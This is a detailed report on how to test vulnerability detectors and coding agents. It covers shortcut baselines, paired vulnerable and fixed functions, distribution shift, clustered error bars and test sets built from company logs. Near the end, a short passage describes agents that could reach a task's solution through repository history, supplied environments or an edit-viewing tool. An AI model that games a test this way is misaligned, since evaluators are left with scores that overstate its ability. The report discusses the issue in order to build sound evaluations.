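A quick way to look for shortcuts is to train a model that can't understand the code and see how well it does. Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, only on the number of times each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The last column below adds a simpler baseline, a detector that flags every function. Its precision equals the base rate p and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), assuming that the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset.

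| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Best published F1 | Word counts only | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 4.5% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

On Big-Vul, word counts alone are enough for a very high score. On Devign, flagging every function as vulnerable gives a higher F1 than the word counts and comes within three points of the best published model, so F1 is not very informative there. Accuracy is more useful. Calling every function safe would be right about 52% of the time, while the word counts reach 63% and the best published model reaches 68%.

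*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security (2020)* gives examples of such cues. It examined VulDeePecker, a neural detector, on 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. Some buffer sizes occurred in only one class, and punctuation such as commas was among the features that most influenced the detector. A simple linear classifier using short word sequences outperformed VulDeePecker on the same data.

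A strong result from a weak baseline shows that the dataset contains shortcuts, but not that a particular neural model uses them, a distinction Risse and colleagues also make. If the baseline does poorly, a dataset like DiverseVul could still contain shortcuts that word counts don't capture, such as the order of statements. The baseline also has to train and test on the same split as the main model, because otherwise a difference in cross-set duplicates could account for the gap between their scores.

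### Masked or irrelevant input

A team can test whether a detector relies on a shortcut by editing the input and checking whether the verdict changes. If the team deletes the lines that contain the flaw, a detector that recognises the flaw should stop flagging the function. An irrelevant edit, such as renaming a variable, should not change the verdict.

*Are We Learning the Right Features? (2025)* used controlled changes of this kind to test five neural detectors. It separated code features that contribute to a vulnerability from those that only tend to occur alongside one. Changes that tested the associated features lowered the recall of detectors that represent code as a graph by up to 29%. Changes that tested the contributing features caused an unwanted change of verdict in only about 2% of cases.

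Adding irrelevant code to training data can also raise a model's precision. Chakraborty and colleagues added dead code (statements that never affect what a program does) to the vulnerable examples in Real-Vul's training set. LineVul's precision rose from 11% to 37%, although its recall fell from 99% to 65%. This fits the idea that the model had been relying on particular words. However, when the researchers tested this by comparing the words that influenced the model in correct and false alarms, they found no significant difference.

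Masking half the lines of a function produces input unlike the code the model was trained on, so a changed prediction may only reflect the strange input. Many flaws also consist of a missing check, which leaves no line to mask. For those, it makes sense to compare the function with the version after a developer added the check.

### Pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions

Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset partly for this comparison. It has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 other functions from 755 projects, split by date so that models train on older code and are tested on newer code. The researchers also paired vulnerable functions with their fixed versions, keeping only pairs that share at least 80% of their text. The paired test set in their paper has 564 pairs, compared with 435 in the version described earlier.

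The detector judges each version separately, which gives four possible outcomes:

- **Correct:** it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one.
- **Both flagged:** it calls both vulnerable.
- **Both cleared:** it calls both safe.
- **Reversed:** it clears the vulnerable version and flags the fixed one.

A model can't get a pair right by relying on features the two versions share, such as the project's naming style or the function's general subject, because those features push both verdicts in the same direction.

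| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, with two worked examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 68% when trained and tested on Big-Vul. That model had an F1 of 3% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul raised it only to 18%. Accuracy was 96% or 97% in all three cases because nearly all the functions are safe.

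GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got noticeably more pairs right than exactly backwards, as the reversed column shows. Random guessing would produce the two results about equally often, which complicates Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even GPT-4 did no better than random guessing. GPT-4's share of correct pairs was low mainly because it gave both versions the same answer nearly 80% of the time. Newer models also often gave both versions the same answer. In tests described in *TREAT (2025)*, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled both functions vulnerable in 72.4% of PrimeVul pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B labeled both safe in 81.3%.

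### How often a model says "vulnerable"

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, calculated pair scores for a detector whose verdicts don't depend on the code. If it flags each function independently with probability q, it flags both functions in a pair with probability q² and clears both with probability (1 − q)². It gets the pair right with probability q(1 − q), and backwards with the same probability. The net score, their name for the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, is therefore zero for any q. A positive net score means that the fix influenced the verdict.

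By contrast, if a team ignores the pairing and scores each function separately, this blind detector gets an F1 of 2q / (1 + 2q), which rises to 0.67 as it flags more functions.

The researchers ran seven models, which they reached through their makers' online services, on six sets of pairs. They also ran 61 open models on 1,000 pairs that they had pooled from several sources. These are some of the results on the pooled pairs:

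| Model | F1 on single functions | Correct pairs | Both flagged | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.67 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.63 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 20.7% | 44.3% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.52 | 10.2% | 41.1% | 3.4% | 6.8 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have similar F1 scores, but Grok classified more than twice as many pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions correctly. Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six datasets, F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, and 0.16 with the share of pairs it got right. The second correlation is indistinguishable from zero with this much data. F1 on a balanced set of vulnerable and fixed functions therefore mostly reflects how readily a model labels a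 function vulnerable.

The share of correct pairs can also mislead on its own. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on that measure, but it also got far more pairs backwards and had a lower net score. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score could not be distinguished from zero. A buyer who sees a paired result should ask for all four outcomes and a margin of error. With 200 pairs, the margin on the share of correct pairs is about 5 points. Only three of the 36 comparisons between neighbouring models in the rankings showed a clear difference.

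Pairs can also contain shortcuts. In 87.5% of the pooled pairs the fixed version is longer, because most fixes add a check. A model shown both versions and asked which is vulnerable could therefore score well by picking the shorter one. Cichoń and Dmitruk encountered this problem when they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the models' internal activations. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the probe typically ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 57% for the written answers of the six models they compared. Where the fix had removed code, the probe was right only about 55% of the time, because it had largely learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add. The probe's results are also some evidence that a single function contains useful clues about whether it is vulnerable, even if those clues don't prove it.

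The study used one prompt and only C and C++ functions, and nobody measured how well human experts would do on the same pairs. Half the functions in a paired test are vulnerable by design, so a good net score doesn't show how many alarms there would be on a whole codebase. To estimate that, a team still needs the false-alarm rate on ordinary code and the precision formula.

### Models that read whole repositories

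By 2026, people were using coding agents to look for vulnerabilities in whole repositories. Function-level results are weak evidence of how well the agents do this. If the facts that determine whether a function is vulnerable are in the calling code, even an excellent security engineer would probably score low on isolated functions.

Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, measured how much access to the rest of the code improves vulnerability detection. They collected 100 pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions along with their full repositories. One function, in a system for managing draft records, checks that a user has permission to publish before publishing a draft. It looks safe on its own, but other files show that the default rule lets anyone publish, and that similar functions check permission for the specific draft, which this one does not do. Given only the function, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2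 and GLM-4.7 got between 19% and 26% of pairs right. When a second, cheaper model explored the repository for them, they got between 30% and 42%.

A model can reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. Sun and Meng had GPT-4.1 compare each explanation with the public report and the fix, and GPT-4.1 judged that 26% to 55% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts rested on faulty reasoning. In *ChainVul*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in 400 model-written reports. Counting any report of a vulnerability as a success matched human reviewers' judgments in only 35% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, while an automatic comparison with the documented cause matched them in 66% to 78%.

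*ChainVul* also suggests that finding the right code is no longer the main difficulty. In about 60% of its 1,000 C and C++ cases, the relevant code extends beyond what the fix changed. Agents nevertheless read 95.6% of the key statements in the vulnerabilities they caught and 87.2% in those they missed, so when they missed a flaw, they had usually read the code containing it.

Like both of these benchmarks, VulnGym and CyberGym start from known vulnerabilities, and they have produced the most contrasting figures for agents. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a repository and the title and description of a published security advisory. The agent must locate where an attacker's input enters and where it does damage, each to within five lines. The best of nine combinations of model and agent software succeeded on 7 of the 31 hardest advisories (22.6%). CyberGym asks agents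 to reproduce known vulnerabilities, and *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Claude Code running the GLM-5.3 model succeeded on 84.5% of its tasks. The two benchmarks' tasks, models and scoring rules all differ. VulnGym's researchers tested only open-weight models and allowed them only to read files, so the strongest agents of late 2026 may score higher than 22.6%. The 84.5% doesn't measure the share of unknown vulnerabilities an agent would find in a firm's code, because CyberGym's tasks use vulnerabilities that someone has already found.

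False alarms have to be counted differently for agents, because an agent doesn't judge every function and so there is no fixed set of safe functions for calculating a false-alarm rate. *Antaeus (2026)* compared agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, among others, with its own system, which examines every function. The agents raised fewer false alarms, but they also inspected only part of the code. They were less consistent as well, with a confirmed vulnerability turning up on average in under 60% of an agent's repeated runs, compared with more than 85% for the *Antaeus* system.

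A team testing such an agent on its own repositories can measure precision directly by having engineers check every finding or a random sample. The team should run the agent several times on both the vulnerable and the fixed copy of the code, and count a success only if the agent reports the right cause in the vulnerable copy and doesn't repeat that report for the fixed one.

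## Testing on other projects, other datasets and later dates

A detector can pass all the earlier checks and still work well only on the projects it trained on. Chromium's developers have their own naming habits and typical mistakes, and a model that has learned these may do worse on another team's code. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Buyers can test for its effects on public code from outside the benchmark.

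### Four sources of new test code

| Test | What it imitates | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole projects | Running the model on an unfamiliar codebase | Later code, and other ways of collecting and labelling code |
| Hold out later dates | Training the model now and using it next year | Unfamiliar projects, if the same ones supply both the old and the new code |
| Use a second dataset | Moving to code that someone else collected | Which of the many differences changed the score |
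| Replace artificial cases with real ones | Moving from textbook flaws to flaws developers made | Flaws that nobody has found and recorded |

To hold out projects, a team assigns each one entirely to training or entirely to testing, which also keeps many duplicates from appearing in both sets. The choice of test projects matters because an insurer, for example, would learn little about a model's accuracy on its own web applications by testing it on three image-processing libraries in C.

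To test on later dates, a team picks a cutoff, trains on data from before it and tests on data from after it. Vulnerabilities complicate this because people often report a flaw long after the code was written. A function written in 2015 whose flaw was found in 2020 would have looked safe in 2018. Labelling it "vulnerable" in a training set with a 2018 cutoff gives the model information from the future, so the training labels should include only what people knew at the cutoff.

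A team can also split the data by both project and date. Testing on newer code from projects in the training data shows the effect of time, and testing on older code from other projects shows the effect of the project. Testing on newer code from other projects is closest to the conditions most buyers face.

Someone buying a finished model can't hold anything out of its training data. If the makers list the projects they trained on, the buyer can test on other projects. For a large language model, which has probably seen most popular public code, the safest test data is code written after its training cutoff.

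### Four detectors on Chromium and Debian

The best-known test of this kind changed several things at once. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues took four neural detectors with high published scores and ran them on real code. (This is not the Chakraborty who led the Real-Vul study.) Two of the detectors, VulDeePecker and SySeVR, had been trained on recorded vulnerabilities, often edited to isolate the flaw, and on programs written to demonstrate flaws. Russell and colleagues had trained one version of their detector on the artificial Juliet programs and another on open-source functions labelled by code scanners. The fourth detector, Devign, had been trained on two real projects, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU.

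The researchers built their new dataset, ReVeal, from security fixes in Chromium and Debian's Linux kernel. They followed the usual rule of labeling a function vulnerable if a fix changed it, and added the fixed versions as clean examples. About 9% of the 18,169 examples are vulnerable.

They first trained each detector on the kind of data its makers had used and ran it on the new code. Then they trained it again on part of the new code and tested it on the rest, repeating this 30 times with random splits and taking the median. The table shows F1 on the ReVeal data.

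| Detector | Published F1 | Used as trained | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.4% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| SySeVR | 85.2% | 10.4% | 30.3% |
| Russell and colleagues (Juliet version) | 84.0% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Devign | 73.3% | 16.7% | 29.9% |

The researchers also ran these tests on the FFmpeg and QEMU data. Across both datasets, F1 fell by an average of about 73% when they used the detectors as trained, and about 54% after they retrained them. These are relative falls, so a 73% drop takes an F1 of 85% down to 23%.

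With 9% of functions vulnerable, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 16.8%, and all four detectors in the table scored lower than that as trained. The version of Russell and colleagues' detector trained on open-source functions scored higher, though its F1 fell from 56.6% to 23.7%. It had the lowest published score but transferred best to the new code, perhaps because its training code was real even though its labels were unreliable.

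VulDeePecker's precision fell from 86.9% to 11.1% on the new code, and retraining raised it only to 17.7%. Part of the fall is because the new data had a smaller share of vulnerable examples than the original data, where it was about 31%. But this difference would have lowered precision only to about 60% if the detector's recall and false-alarm rate had stayed the same. The detector also missed far more vulnerable functions, with a recall of 14% on the new code compared with the roughly 84% implied by its published precision and F1.

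Some of the published scores were already too high, so the move to new code does not explain the whole 73% or 54% drop. VulDeePecker cuts functions into short slices and replaces names with placeholders such as VAR1, which makes some different pieces of code identical. After this step, about 67% of the examples in its original data were duplicates.

Devign's fall has another cause, a failure to reproduce the published result. Its developers had not released their code, so Chakraborty and colleagues wrote their own version. It scored 57.2% on FFmpeg and QEMU, the two projects behind the published 73.3%. That 16-point gap counts towards the 54% average. Flagging every function in that dataset as vulnerable would have scored 62%.

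The retrained scores may still be too high. Because the splits were random, functions from Chromium appeared in both training and testing, so the experiment didn't measure how a retrained detector would do on a third project. The researchers then built their own detector, also called ReVeal, which represents code as a graph and balances the two classes during training. It reached an F1 of 41% on the new data, higher than any of the other four detectors. In the later Real-Vul study, the ReVeal detector's precision on ten whole projects was 10%.

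### Planted bugs and real ones

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, changed one thing at a time, which makes their results easier to interpret. They studied small mistakes in Python, such as using the wrong variable or operator, or passing arguments in the wrong order. Real examples are scarce, so researchers usually make training data by planting such bugs in correct programs. Detectors trained this way often score above 90% on planted bugs, but earlier work found precision of 10% or less on real repositories.

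The team trained a detector for wrong variables on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with planted bugs, then tested it in three steps:

1. On more planted bugs, made the same way, it was nearly perfect.
2. They replaced the planted bugs with real ones from GitHub. Precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%.
3. They added a large amount of correct code, to imitate how rare bugs are. Precision fell to 3%.

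The second step shows that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones, and the third shows what happens when correct code vastly outnumbers buggy code. A single test on real repositories would have combined the two effects, so a team might have tried to fix the wrong one.

To get better training data, He and colleagues then collected real bugs from the history of public repositories, together with the correct functions around them, and split the data by repository. The test set for wrong-variable bugs had 336 real bugs and 61,539 correct functions from 170 repositories.

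| Training data for the wrong-variable detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% |
| Planted and real bugs mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs among mostly correct code | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs among mostly correct code | 64.8% | 13.7% |

The detector trained only on real bugs had just 626 examples and labeled every function as correct. Training on planted bugs first and then on real ones gave the best results. The detector trained only on planted bugs found 119 of the 336 bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms, while the one trained in two stages found 46 and raised 25. Most teams would prefer the two-stage detector, although it misses about six bugs out of seven.

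Real bugs from a project's history are still a selected sample, because the researchers could recognise a bug only if a developer had fixed it and the fix matched a simple pattern, such as swapping one variable for another. They therefore ran the two-stage detectors on the current versions of more than a thousand other repositories. Two of the researchers independently judged 100 random warnings of each type and settled their disagreements by discussion.

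For wrong variables, 50 of the 100 warnings were bugs, 10 were lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. Counting the lesser problems as correct gives a precision of 60%, give or take 10 points. That agrees with the 65% from the test set, so a buyer could have relied on the test set's figure for precision. The scan couldn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the detector missed.

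Of 100 warnings about wrong operators, 6 were bugs, 80 were breaches of Python convention and 14 were false alarms. Precision is therefore 6% if only bugs count as correct warnings, and 86% if breaches of convention count too. Of 100 warnings about arguments in the wrong order, 80 were false alarms, mostly about functions that exist only in one repository and that the model had never seen. The model may therefore do poorly at a company whose code mostly calls its own internal functions.

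### When the second dataset is easier

A model's score can also rise on new data. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) built BenchVul, a test set covering the 25 types of weakness that MITRE, which catalogues software flaws, ranks as most dangerous. For each type, it has 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. Reviewers judged 253 of 275 sampled pairs correct. The team trained the same model, UniXcoder, on several datasets and compared its accuracy on part of each dataset with its accuracy on BenchVul. Guessing would score 50%.

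| Training data | Test from the same dataset | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% |

The model trained on Big-Vul had the highest score on its own data and the lowest on BenchVul. Its recall on BenchVul was 91% and its precision 51%, so it flagged about nine functions in ten. The last column shows that little of the drop in its score comes from the difference in languages (BenchVul covers several, Big-Vul only C and C++).

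The ranking of models didn't transfer either. Of six models trained on Big-Vul, the three most accurate on its own test set were the three least accurate on BenchVul. All six scored between 51% and 58% on BenchVul, so their order there means little, but a buyer who chose among them by Big-Vul score would have gained no accuracy on BenchVul.

TitanVul, the team's own training set, combines seven public datasets, with duplicates removed and language models checking that each change really fixes a vulnerability. The model trained on it scored 18 points higher on BenchVul than on TitanVul. A model can't be better suited to BenchVul than to its own training data, so BenchVul must contain easier or cleaner cases. That is plausible, because people checked its pairs and kept only those a reader can understand from a single function. The two sets also come largely from the same seven sources, although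 the team removed functions that appeared in both.

Li and colleagues then added artificial vulnerabilities to TitanVul, and accuracy on BenchVul rose again, to 87.4%. This gain is harder to trust because the same generator, a group of cooperating language models, had written some of BenchVul's test cases where real examples were scarce. For passwords and keys written directly into code, the public datasets contained only 21 examples, so at least 29 of the 50 vulnerable test functions must be artificial. Accuracy on that type rose from 60% to 83%. No function appeared in both training and testing, but the model may have learned the generator's style as well as the weakness.

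The most favourable transfer result comes from Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025), in *Data and Context Matter*. They built VulGate, a training set of 236,663 functions, about half of them vulnerable. It deliberately includes many pairs of nearly identical functions, only one of which has the flaw. They report that performance fell only 4% to 6% on PrimeVul, compared with the 40% to 70% that other studies had found on unseen data.

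A buyer should be cautious about calling PrimeVul unseen here, because VulGate combines ten earlier datasets, including PrimeVul itself and DiverseVul. Li and colleagues found that DiverseVul contains about 70% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities. The reliability of the transfer result therefore depends on how thoroughly PrimeVul's test functions were removed from the training data.

The share of vulnerable functions is another reason for caution. On VulGate's balanced test set, the best model had a recall of 90% and a precision of 87.7%, so it wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe functions. Only 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the model's precision on all of PrimeVul would be about 18% and its F1 about 30%. A fall of 4% to 6% is possible only if the PrimeVul test set was also roughly balanced or the model raised far fewer false alarms on it.

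The result still suggests that broad, cleaned training data helps, and other evidence supports this. When Li and colleagues trained UniXcoder on all the public datasets combined, without their checks on each fix, it scored 64.7% on BenchVul, 12 points below the model trained on TitanVul.

### Three parts of a drop

Suppose a model scores S on the benchmark and S′ on a new test. Write A for the score it would get on an unlimited supply of fresh items from the benchmark's own population, and A′ for the same thing on the new population. Then

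S − S′ = (S − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − S′)

Each bracket has its own cause:

- **S − A** is mostly overfitting to the benchmark's test items, plus some luck in which items it contains. It can arise without anyone training on the test set, for example when developers try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best.
- **A − A′** is the difference between the two populations. The new items may be harder, or they may need something the model never learned.
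- **A′ − S′** is sampling error in the new test.

A drop in accuracy on new code shows that the benchmark score was wrong for its own population only if overfitting caused some of the drop. If the whole drop comes from differences between the two populations, the score was accurate but doesn't apply to the new code.

A lower score on a new test is not enough to prove overfitting, because even a close imitation of the original test can be harder. When models scored lower on the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, overfitting was an obvious possible cause, since researchers had been tuning models against the original test pictures for years. But if tuning had produced much of their scores, the models that benefited most from it should have dropped furthest and changed the ranking, and the ranking held. A new test can also be easier, which explains TitanVul's gain of 18 points.

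Li and colleagues use "overfitting" more loosely, for models that learn quirks of a dataset, such as Big-Vul's typical wording. This usage can confuse the analysis. Those quirks would also help on fresh items from Big-Vul, so their effect belongs in A − A′. A test on another dataset would reveal the problem, whereas collecting more Big-Vul functions would not.

A reference model can help separate the causes of a drop in accuracy. Suppose the model under test falls from 70% to 55% on new items, while an older model that nobody tuned on this benchmark falls from 50% to 40%. The new items are clearly harder, which probably accounts for about 10 of the 15 points. The other 5 may come from overfitting, or the new items may be especially hard for the first model. This estimate is rough because models with different starting scores don't always lose the same number of points on harder items.

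Retraining on the new data instead tests whether better training data would help. SySeVR's F1 on the Chromium and Debian data tripled after retraining, so much of its poor performance came from its original training data. VulDeePecker barely improved, which suggests that the model itself or the difficulty of the task limited its performance.

### Sampling error when items come from a few projects

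Tests on held-out projects are often small, especially when vulnerabilities are rare. *VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for compiled programs that uses one language model to translate machine code back into C and another to detect vulnerabilities in the result. The detector's recall was 44% on held-out functions from projects it had trained on, but 28% on three projects it had never seen, the programming language PHP and the libraries openjpeg and poppler.

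The second test used three new projects and also gave the detector translated code, whereas the first test had used original source code. Grasso and colleagues therefore also ran the detector on the original source code of the new projects. Recall was again 28%, so the translation was not the main cause of the fall.

The difference in recall might be due to chance. The new projects had 1,077 functions, but only 29 were vulnerable, and the detector found 8 of them, a recall of 28%. The 95% interval runs from 12% to 44%, and recall on familiar projects was 44%. The detector may well be worse on new projects, but 29 vulnerable functions are too few to tell.

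Even that interval may be too narrow. It is about what the usual formula gives for 29 independent items, but functions from the same project are not independent. They share authors, libraries and coding habits, so a model that does poorly on one will probably do poorly on others. Statisticians call such a group a cluster.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. A team tests a coding agent on 40 tasks from each of ten held-out projects. The agent scored 68% on the benchmark. On the new projects it resolves these shares of the tasks:

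80%, 75%, 70%, 65%, 60%, 60%, 55%, 50%, 45%, 40%

The average is 60%. If the 400 tasks are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or 2.4 points, and the 95% interval is about 55% to 65%. The benchmark score of 68% is above this interval, so the drop looks real.

To allow for clusters, the team treats each project's score as a single observation. With J projects and a standard deviation s between their scores, the standard error is

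SE = s / √J

Here s is 12.9 points and J is 10, so the standard error is 4.1 points. With only ten observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from about 51% to 69%. It now includes the benchmark score of 68%, so the test hasn't shown that the agent does worse on new projects. The 400 tasks estimate the average about as precisely as 144 independent tasks would.

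More tasks from the same ten projects would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between projects. Even unlimited tasks from each would only reduce the margin of error from 9 points to about 7. Testing twenty projects with 20 tasks each would also reduce it to about 7 points, with the same number of runs as now.

When projects supply unequal numbers of tasks, as they usually do, a team can use a cluster bootstrap. A program draws projects at random with replacement until it has as many as the original test, keeps all the tasks of each project it draws, and recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. With only three projects, as in *VulDec*, neither method works well, because three projects give very little information about how much projects differ.

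When a team compares two models on the same projects, it should subtract one model's score from the other's within each project and calculate the confidence interval from those differences. A project that is hard for both models then adds much less noise to the comparison.

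## Building a test set from production code and usage logs

Tests on other public projects can show that a model transfers badly, but a company mostly wants to know how the model performs on its own code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats transfer from a public single-repository benchmark to a large company codebase as an assumption to test. The most direct test uses the company's own records, such as closed bugs, accepted code changes, or logs of developers' requests to an existing tool. Turning these records into test items also requires curation, which has its own selection filters.

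### Completions that developers asked for

Code completion offers the clearest evidence that real requests differ from artificial ones. Benchmark builders usually take finished code, delete a token at random and have the model fill the gap. *When Code Completion Fails* (Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues, 2019) compared such gaps with 15,245 completions that 66 developers accepted while writing C# in Visual Studio. The artificial gaps were in the same files, so the surrounding code was the same.

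Aye, Kim and Li (2020), in *Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets*, ran a similar comparison at Facebook, using names sampled from the company's committed code and completions that its programmers had accepted. In both studies, the models in this table had trained on finished code.

| Study | Model | Measure | Artificial gaps | Real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellendoorn and colleagues | Word-sequence counts, fixed | Mean reciprocal rank | 15.8% | 14.9% |
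| Hellendoorn and colleagues | Word-sequence counts, updated from the developer's own files | Mean reciprocal rank | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Aye and colleagues | Word-sequence counts | First answer correct | 18.3% | 8.1% |
| Aye and colleagues | Neural network, whole words | First answer correct | 46.2% | 20.3% |
| Aye and colleagues | Neural network, parts of words | First answer correct | 54.2% | 31.2% |

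Developers request completions for words that are harder to predict. More than a quarter of the requests in Visual Studio were for methods defined in the same project, and the best model did worst on those. The slowest 10% of requests took up more than half of the time developers spent on completion, and on slow requests the best model's mean reciprocal rank was only 19%. An average that counts every request equally doesn't show how much of developers' time goes to requests the model handles poorly.

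The logs are also incomplete. They held nearly 200,000 completion events, but developers accepted a suggestion in only 24% of them, and about two-thirds of those accepted events lacked details the researchers needed. Every usable item is a word that Visual Studio had offered and a developer had chosen, and any test set made from accepted suggestions favours the tool that made them. Hellendoorn and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as absolute performance, and they left out a comparison with Visual Studio's own ranking.

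Aye and colleagues also trained models on 3.4 million logged completions. When they tested whole-word neural networks on committed code, the one trained on committed code beat the one trained on logs, 46.2% to 31.9%. On logged requests, the log-trained model won, 33.1% to 20.3%, so a team that tested only on committed code would have kept the worse model. The log-trained model also did better in a live trial, where developers randomly assigned to it accepted 6.2% more suggestions per day.

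That gain is less certain than it looks. The researchers ran the trial until the result was statistically significant, which makes a chance result more likely, and they counted each developer's days as separate observations. They also didn't remove duplicates between training and test data. Still, the offline gap is large and appeared with all three kinds of model.

### Turning a finished change into a test item

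The team should start from a complete list, such as every bug closed in a chosen period, and draw from it at random. Engineers who nominate cases tend to remember the interesting ones. Choosing a period after the model's training cutoff also lowers the risk of contamination.

Next, the team has to restore the code to how it was before the change. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) check out the old version and limit code search to what existed before the fix. Meta found this impractical because its search services index only recent code and its build tools expire after 30 to 365 days, as Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) explain in *REAP*. They instead start from the current code and undo only the change each task is based on. Some changes can't be undone cleanly because later edits conflict with them, and more tasks drop out every month,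 so Meta rebuilds its test set regularly. Scores from different rebuilds are comparable only on the tasks they share.

Agents may be able to find the answer in places that are easy to overlook. A repository's history may contain the fix. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes having to alter SWE-Bench Pro's supplied environment so that agents couldn't read solutions in it. Jha and colleagues removed requests at Meta that named the finished change, such as "address the CI failure on diff D123", because an agent could look it up. They also warn that a tool for viewing local edits might show the agent the undo operation, which is the fix in reverse.

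The tests then have to fail consistently on the old code and pass consistently with the fix. Meta's first version ran each test once on the old code. Faults in the build system made unrelated tests fail, and the pipeline counted these failures as evidence of the bug. Those tests later passed even when the agent had changed nothing, which inflated the scores. The current version first has a language model discard tests unrelated to the change, then runs the rest three times on the old code and uses only the third result. It doesn't rerun them with the fix, because they had recently passed on the main codebase.

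A smaller team can run every test several times in both states, but this reliably catches only the flakiest tests. A test that fails at random one time in ten will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time. The team should also score an agent that submits an empty change and check that it gets zero.

Old code and logged requests may contain passwords, keys and customer records. Deleting them from the current files isn't enough if the agent can read the version history. Replacing them with dummy values in the same format usually keeps the code working, but the team has to rerun the tests afterwards. Consent also limits which logs a team can use. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) started with over a million logged uses of a completion tool and kept about 200,000 that included the surrounding code, which users had to opt in to share. The researchers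 could not publish the data. *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) notes that Facebook could record code snippets only because the work stayed inside the company.

### Filters that return by the back door

The items that survive all this look much like those in a public benchmark, because the same practical problems lead to the same rules.

| Rule | Who applies it | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The work ended in an accepted change | Google, Meta | Abandoned requests and unsolved bugs |
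| A test fails without the change | Google, Meta | Untested code, most documentation and visual design |
| One request led to one change | Google, Meta | Long negotiations and work spread over several changes |
| The fix is under 150 lines | Google | Large repairs |
| The report has no screenshots | Google | Many problems with how a screen looks |
| The change undoes cleanly | Meta | Code that developers edit often |
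| The developer kept the tool's output | Meta, both completion studies | Requests on which the old tool failed |

The rule about tests probably matters most for teams like the insurance claims team, whose older code may have few tests. It also excludes some kinds of work more than others. For example, deleting unused code rarely makes a test fail, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their filters keep too few such tasks.

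Curators can also change an item instead of dropping it. Google discards bugs whose tests require a name or message that the report never mentions. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) instead adds written requirements and the names the tests expect. Without these additions, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The tests probably rejected some good solutions, so the lower figures understate the models' ability. But the higher figures measure performance on tasks where someone has already written down every detail that matters. An in-house team that edits its requests should keep the originals and report how many it changed.

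### Google's bugs and SWE-bench

Before applying their strictest filters, Rondon and colleagues compared 2,000 bugs from Google's tracker with SWE-bench. Only 18% of the Google reports contained at least two words that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench, so an agent working from them has fewer clues about where to look. About 40% of Google's fixes were under 100 lines, compared with almost all of SWE-bench's. Google's fixes also touched more files, and their most common languages were Java, C++, TypeScript, Kotlin and Python.

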